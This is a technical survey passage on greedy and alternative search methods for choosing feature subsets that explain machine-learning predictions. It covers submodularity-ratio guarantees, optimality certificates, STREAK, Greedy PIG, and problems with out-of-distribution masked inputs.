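The helpful condition, that features are independent given the label, is natural when the features are generated from the label. For example, a simple model of spam assumes that each word appears independently of the others among spam emails. The condition is much less natural when explaining a model, whose label is computed from the features. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have both a job and savings, and the two columns are independent overall. Among rejected applicants, everyone with a job lacks savings, so the columns are no longer independent. If each column is 1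 half the time, each provides 0.31 bits about the label on its own and the two together provide 0.81, so γ is 0.77, compared with zero for a parity function.

Approximate independence is enough for a weaker guarantee. Suppose that, once the label and the features already in the set are known, any other features provide at most ε bits about a further feature. The joint gain of k features then exceeds the sum of their individual gains by at most kε. Carrying this error through the greedy proof gives

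I(G_k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (I(O) − kε),

where G_k is the greedy set and O the best set of size k. For k = 5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most about 0.06 bits, out of at most one bit for a yes-or-no label. But checking ε means measuring dependence among many features at once, which takes a lot of data. Mutual information is itself hard to estimate. With ten yes-or-no columns, a yes-or-no label and 10,000 rows, the usual estimate is too high by about 0.07 bits even if the columns have nothing to do with the label.

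### A guarantee for a different question

The guarantee for a redesigned objective covers only that objective. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone with a fraud flag, which one applicant in a thousand has, and otherwise approves half of the applicants based on salary and debt. The flag raises the global sufficient score by only about 0.0005, so a short global explanation will list salary and debt. But for an applicant with the flag, the flag alone determines the decision. The global explanation correctly describes the model's behaviour across applicants, but it would mislead an applicant who has the flag.

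The global contrastive objective can also leave out features that matter. In the 30-column model, redrawing column 1 changes the label with probability 0.45. Greedy selection picks column 1 first and then adds column 3, for a score of 0.495 out of a possible 0.5. Column 2 matters as much as column 1 but adds nothing to the score once column 1 can vary, so a reader could easily conclude that the model doesn't use column 2. A set scores well if it contains, for each part of the model's behaviour, some feature that can change it, and one column from an interaction is enough for that.

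Choosing a narrower distribution can bring the contrastive guarantee closer to a single prediction. For one photograph, the features can be 30 independent switches, each of which shows or greys out one patch, as in LIME. The global contrastive score of S is then the probability that redrawing the switches in S changes the label, averaged over random maskings of that photograph. Because the switches are independent by construction, greedy selection has the 63% guarantee even though the score is computed by querying the network directly.

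A greedy search for five patches scores 140 sets. With 1,000 random maskings, each redrawn once per set, this takes 141,000 runs, or about two and a half minutes at a millisecond each. The scores also have sampling error. The average is now over altered versions of the photograph instead of other people's applications, but it still changes the question, because the score identifies patches that affect the label when about half of the picture is grey. If the network gives the same wrong label to nearly every half-grey version, all the scores are close to zero, and the guarantee applies to an explanation that gives almost no information about why the network recognized the flower.

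## Checking a greedy explanation when no theorem applies

For an objective such as p(x_S), the network's probability for a label when only the patches in S are visible, no theorem limits how far the greedy set can fall below the best one. A user can still test a particular greedy set, and one test needs no further runs of the network. A probability can't exceed 1, so a greedy set that scores 0.95 has at least 95% of the best score, whether or not the objective is monotone. If the empty set scores 0.1, the greedy set has at least 0.85/0.9, or 94%, of the best possible improvement over the empty set. When the greedy score is low, this test is inconclusive, because the best set may score just as low.

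### Searching again in other ways

Exhaustive search finds the best set where it is feasible. Trying every set of five patches out of 30 takes under three minutes per photograph at a millisecond per run. The result holds only for that photograph, but a user can repeat the search on a random sample. A sample of 50 photographs takes about two hours. If greedy selection reaches at least 95% of the best score on all 50, the user can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 94% of photographs drawn in the same way.

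Larger problems need checks that take less computation. An earlier model illustrates what these checks can miss. It has 30 yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if features 1 to 5 are all 1, or if at least 16 of the other 25 are. For the all-ones input, with the free features drawn at random, the set of features 1 to 5 scores 1, but greedy selection picks five of the other 25.

| Search | Evaluations | Score of the set it finds |
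|---|---|---|
| Greedy forward selection | 140 | 0.43 |
| Swapping, starting from the greedy set | 125 more | 0.43 |
| Beam search, width 3 | At most 360 | 0.43 |
| Backward elimination, random tie-breaking | 450 | 1 in about 11% of runs, otherwise 0.43 |
| Restart from the most strongly interacting pair | 547 | 1 |
| Exhaustive search | 142,506 | 1 |

*Swapping* tries replacing each chosen feature with each unchosen one, makes the best replacement, and repeats until no replacement improves the score. In the credit-rating example, where greedy selection ended with the rating and salary, swapping the rating for savings raises R² from 0.74 to 1. Swapping doesn't help in the 30-feature model, because the score rises only if at least four picks change at once. Replacing one pick with feature 1, for example, lowers the score from 0.43 to 0.37.

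Backward elimination starts with all features fixed, and removing any one of them first leaves the score at 1. If it breaks these ties at random, it usually removes one of features 1 to 5 early and cannot add it back, so running it several times with different removal orders is worthwhile. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses two orders in its greedy baselines, a fixed one and one that first tries to remove the features to which the output is least sensitive.

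If another search finds a higher score, the greedy set is not the best. Forward selection, swapping and beam search all reach 0.43 here, but their agreement does not prove that no other set scores higher.

Restarting from pairs can find features that help mainly together. The *interaction* of features i and j is

f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅).

Features 1 and 2 raise the score by 2.8 percentage points each and by 8.3 together, so their interaction is 2.8 points. Two of the other 25 features raise it by 3.8 points each and by 8.5 together, so their interaction is 0.9 points. Features 1 and 2 are the right pair to start from, so pairs are better ranked by interaction than by score. Starting from that pair, greedy selection then adds features 3, 4 and 5.

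This check misses interactions that appear only among three or more features, as in three-feature parity. It is also sensitive to noise, because each interaction combines four scores. With random fills, detecting an interaction of 2.8 points at three standard errors takes about 6,800 independent draws per set, or over three million runs for all the pairs.

Two searches can also return different sets with nearly the same score without either having failed. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses beam search to collect sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the image is blurred, and that have no smaller subset with this property. A single photograph often has several such sets. A user who sees only the set from greedy search could wrongly conclude that the network needs those particular patches.

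### A certificate for a single run

For a monotone objective with a known submodularity ratio γ, the gains still available after a search put an upper limit on how much better any other set can be. Let S be the set to check and O the best set of size k.

1. Adding the features of S to O can't lower the score, so f(O) ≤ f(S ∪ O).
2. The score f(S ∪ O) is f(S) plus the joint gain of the features in O that S lacks. By the definition of γ, this joint gain is at most 1/γ times the sum of their individual gains.
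3. S lacks at most k features of O, so their individual gains add up to at most the sum of the k largest remaining gains.

Therefore

f(O) ≤ f(S) + (1/γ) × (sum of the k largest remaining gains).

*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) gives this bound for submodular objectives, where γ = 1, and credits it to a 1978 paper by Minoux. In that case the user needs only the gains. Checking a greedy set of five patches out of 30 takes one more round of 25 evaluations.

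In the spam filter example, the greedy pair "urgent" and "invoice" covers 10 emails, and the only remaining word, "prize", would add two, so no pair can cover more than 12. The greedy pair therefore has at least 83% of the best pair's score, compared with the general guarantee of 75% for k = 2.

The same inequality holds for every smaller set that greedy selection built, and the search has already computed the gains for those sets. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) therefore takes the smallest of these bounds. Zhang, Tang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, develop newer bounds for submodular objectives where each item has a weight and the total weight of the selected items is limited.

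For a surrogate, the eigenvalue bound can provide a lower bound on γ. With 30 patches and 1,000 masked images, γ for LIME's regression is at least about 0.68. Suppose the greedy set reaches an R² of 0.60 and the five largest remaining gains add up to 0.06. The best R² is then at most 0.60 + 0.06/0.68 ≈ 0.69, so the greedy set reaches at least 87% of the best R². Before the search, the eigenvalue bound guaranteed only about 50% of the best R².

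When γ is unknown, the certificate is circular, because small remaining gains rule out a much better set only if the features don't interact strongly, which the user doesn't know. In the regression with salary, the regional average and the repayment record, greedy selection picks the repayment record first, for an R² of 0.292. The two remaining gains are then 0.25 and 0. With the correct γ of 0.36, the best pair can score at most 0.292 + 0.25/0.36 = 0.986, so the greedy pair, which scores 0.542, has at least 55% of the best score. A user who assumed γ = 1 would get a limit of 0.542 and conclude that the greedy pair is optimal, although the best pair scores 0.694.

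The first step also requires a monotone objective. With p(x_S) as the objective, adding the greedy patches to the best set can lower its score, so the best score can exceed the limit even if γ is known.

### Why samples overstate γ

One way to estimate γ is to compute the fraction in its definition for random choices of L, the features already in the set, and S, the group joining them, and keep the smallest result. If the scores are exact, this estimate is either correct or too high, because γ in the definition that Khanna and colleagues use is the minimum over all permitted choices, and the minimum of a sample can't be lower. Any guarantee based on the estimate is then also either correct or too high.

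The error can be large. In the earlier conjunction of five features, γ is 0.16. If the model has 30 features, the only group of five that gives this fraction is the one with all five relevant features. A group with three of them gives 0.43. Among 100 random groups of five, the group with the most relevant features will most likely have three, so the estimate would be 0.43 and the apparent guarantee 35% instead of 15%.

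Samples can still refute a claim. A single fraction of 0.1 proves that γ is at most 0.1, and a single negative gain proves that the objective isn't monotone. With random fills, neither conclusion is certain, because noise can produce a low fraction or a negative gain. Fractions with a joint gain close to zero are especially unreliable.

The fraction is also useful after another search has found a better set. If L is the greedy set and S is the set of features found only in the better set, a low fraction shows that greedy selection missed those features because they help mainly together.

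### STREAK, an early test on a black-box network

The flower experiment of Elenberg and colleagues was an early attempt to maximize p(x_S) for a large network. Instead of plain greedy selection, they used STREAK, an algorithm for data that arrives one item at a time and doesn't fit in memory. Its basic rule has a threshold τ:

- If S has fewer than k features and the next feature would add at least τ/k to the score, add it.
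- Otherwise, discard it permanently.

If S fills up, its score is at least τ, because each of the k features added at least τ/k. S stays nearly empty if the threshold is too high, and fills with weak features if it is too low. The right value depends on the best score, which is unknown, so STREAK runs several copies of the rule with different thresholds. Each threshold is 1 − ε times the one above it, where ε is a tolerance the user chooses. The highest single-feature score so far determines the range of thresholds. At the end, STREAK returns the best set from any copy, or the best single feature if that scores higher.

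For a monotone objective with submodularity ratio γ and features in random order, its average score is at least the following share of the best score:

(1 − ε) · (γ/2) · (3 − e^(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − e^(−γ/2))).

STREAK's guarantee is only about 1.6% of the optimum even with γ = 1 and a negligible ε, compared with 63% for plain greedy selection. With γ = 0.4, it falls to 0.15%. Elenberg and colleagues attribute the low figure to their proof. For submodular objectives, STREAK does the same computation as an earlier algorithm with a much better guarantee.

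The random order matters because, in the worst order, no algorithm that stores only a vanishing share of the features can guarantee a constant share of the best score, even when γ is 0.5. In the construction that proves this, some useful features add nothing until their partners arrive. If they come first, they score the same as worthless features, and the algorithm discards most of them. For a photograph split into 30 patches, the user can avoid this problem by shuffling the patches or keeping them all in memory.

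STREAK's guarantee doesn't cover the flower test, because p(x_S) isn't monotone in general. With at most 30 patches and k = 5, STREAK ran about ten times faster than LIME, averaged over 40 runs on eight example explanations. LIME was slower mostly because it has to classify many altered images. Plain greedy selection would probably have been fast too, since it needs at most 140 runs of the network.

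The evidence for the quality of STREAK's explanations is a set of example images. In four of them, showing a rose, a sunflower and two daisies, STREAK picked patches on the flower, while some versions of LIME picked background. STREAK's patches look sensible to a person, but the examples don't show that the network relies on those patches. The comparison also leaves out the best possible score and the score of plain greedy selection.

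### Later comparisons of search methods

Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017), in *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints*, tested a randomized alternative on the same kind of objective. In each round, *residual random greedy* computes all the marginal gains and adds a feature chosen at random from the top k, where k is the number of places left. To choose ten patches, it draws first from the top ten, then from the top nine, and so on. Under rules such as "at most one feature from each group", its average score is at least (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) times the best possible score, which is 8% for γ = 0.4.

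The image test used one photograph of a dog and a cat, cut into 25 patches, with k = 10 and the label "Bernese mountain dog". Residual random greedy selected the dog's whole head and scored higher than plain greedy, which selected the dog's nose, part of its body and the cat's head. This shows that plain greedy can miss a better set, but one photograph can't show how often that happens. In the other experiments, on regression, video summaries and gene sequences, the two methods performed about equally well.

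In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of choosing features in rounds. They started from integrated gradients, which gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up how strongly each pixel value affects the output along the way. The standard version ranks all pixel values at once, much like the oblivious rule, so copies of one useful feature can take all the top places. Greedy PIG fixes the top few values, recomputes the ranking for the rest, and repeats.

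They then revealed the pixel values of 1,466 photographs in ranked order and measured the network's average probability for its original label. Greedy PIG reached 0.85 and the one-shot version 0.26, although both used 2,000 gradient steps. In a second test, they combined four photographs into a grid and counted how often most of the top 15,000 values for a label fell in the correct quarter. The rate rose from 66% to 83%, based on 25 grids.

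The first result is partly due to the method's design, because the method searches for values that raise the same probability the test measures. Neither test compares its results with the best possible set, which is infeasible to find with 150,528 values per image. Axiotis and colleagues also leave open which realistic assumptions about the objective would support a guarantee.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced *parallel local search* for text. It runs ten searches, each starting from a random set of words. Each search repeatedly tries swapping visible words for hidden ones and keeps a swap only if it improves the score. Most methods in the paper had a budget of 1,000 passes through the network.

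One of their scores, *comprehensiveness*, measures how much the network's confidence falls without the chosen words, averaged over several set sizes. The next table gives the average fall in percentage points for short film reviews and for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on passages of about 120 words.

| Method | Short film reviews | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Random search | 56.1 | 55.8 |
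| Parallel local search | 56.3 | 72.8 |
| Exhaustive search | 56.3 | Not feasible |

On the short reviews, local search almost matched the true optimum, but so did random search. These reviews typically had ten words or fewer. With ten words, there are only 307 ways to hide one, two or five of them, so 1,000 passes can cover nearly all the options. On the longer passages, the choice of search mattered much more. Across the datasets, parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. The comparison doesn't include greedy selection on the same objective.

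In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) included greedy search as a beam search of width 1. They ranked all the words in a film review and, for each set S of top-ranked words, took the network's output for S alone minus its output for the review without S. The objective is the average of this difference over all sizes of S.

| Method | Average score | Seconds per explanation |
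|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| Greedy selection | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.720 | 4.37 |

Greedy selection reached 97% of the widest beam's score. Zhou and Shah call exhaustive search impossible for reviews that average 19 words, because there are about 10^17 orderings. But the objective is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on which words rank at the top, not on their order. A program could score each of the 524,288 subsets of 19 words once and use those scores to find the best ordering. At a millisecond per subset, this would take about nine minutes per review and show how close the beam comes to the optimum.

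Submodularity can't explain the good result. *PhaseWin* (2026) points out that scores which reward both keeping and removing the chosen features have a symmetry that conflicts with submodularity. Let h(S) be the output with only S visible minus the output with only the rest visible. Swapping S with the rest flips the sign of h. The swap would keep a submodular h submodular, but the sign flip would make it supermodular. h would therefore have to be both, so each feature would always add the same amount. *PhaseWin* attributes the success of greedy search to the score's tendency to rise as features are added, and to tests that reward early gains.

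Recent comparisons with exact optima mostly concern other kinds of explanation. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for the lowest-cost set of neurons that is enough to preserve the behaviour of a network whose wiring follows a map of a nervous system. With ten neurons, greedy search matched exhaustive search in all 21 combinations of test case and random seed. *ApproxBrain* argues that greedy search is effectively exact at this size because it can test every single-neuron removal. But testing every single removal doesn't guarantee an optimal set in general, since backward elimination missed the best single column in the credit-rating example, which has only three features.

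*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses logical combinations of concepts to describe what a neuron responds to. Its algorithm is guaranteed to find the best combination and takes about as long as a standard beam search. So exact search can be practical for some explanation problems, even when trying every candidate is not.

### When a better score means a worse explanation

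All these searches assume that a higher score means a better explanation. This assumption can fail with masked inputs, because a photograph with 25 grey patches, or a sentence with most of its words hidden, is often *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that learns to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. But the network never saw the mask symbol in training, so its output for it depends largely on factors such as the network's random starting weights. The explanation then partly reflects these factors, although readers expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

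A stronger search can make this worse, because it tries more unfamiliar inputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As a simplified example, suppose all sets of five patches are equally good explanations, but the network's erratic response to grey images shifts each score at random by about 0.05. The last round of greedy selection compares 26 sets, and the top score is typically about 0.10 too high. Exhaustive search compares 142,506 sets, and its top score is about 0.22 too high, even though the set it selects is no better an explanation.

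Hase and colleagues retrained their networks on ordinary texts plus copies with most words hidden, to make masked inputs familiar. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but many explanation scores fell sharply. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness score dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 for random search and from 72.8 to 47.8 for parallel local search. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets that push the network's confidence towards 0 or 1.

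Retraining produces a different network, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the original scores was spurious. Local search kept its lead of about 16 points after retraining, which suggests that the advantage of stronger search doesn't come only from unfamiliar inputs.

Zhou and Shah looked for such exploitation directly and found little. They randomly changed the order of the words in each explanation, expecting the score to collapse if it depended on a few unusual inputs. Beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures but stayed the highest.

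They also trained networks on data where the labels depended only on words or sentences they had planted, so the correct explanation was known. When they added a planted sentence to reviews of both classes, beam search ranked 67% of the planted words at the top and LIME ranked 72%. When they added it to reviews of only one class, beam search ranked 92% at the top and LIME 84%. So beam search scored higher on the objective but didn't consistently recover more of the planted words.

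Few users can retrain the network they are explaining, but most can rescore the chosen sets with a different fill for the patches outside them. Suppose the winner of an exhaustive search scores 0.98 when the other patches are grey but 0.60 when they are blurred, while the greedy set scores 0.93 and 0.90. The greedy set is then the better-supported explanation, even though it scored lower under the original objective. If both sets keep their scores, the network may still be responding to something the grey and blurred fills have in common, so a fill that produces realistic images is a stricter test.
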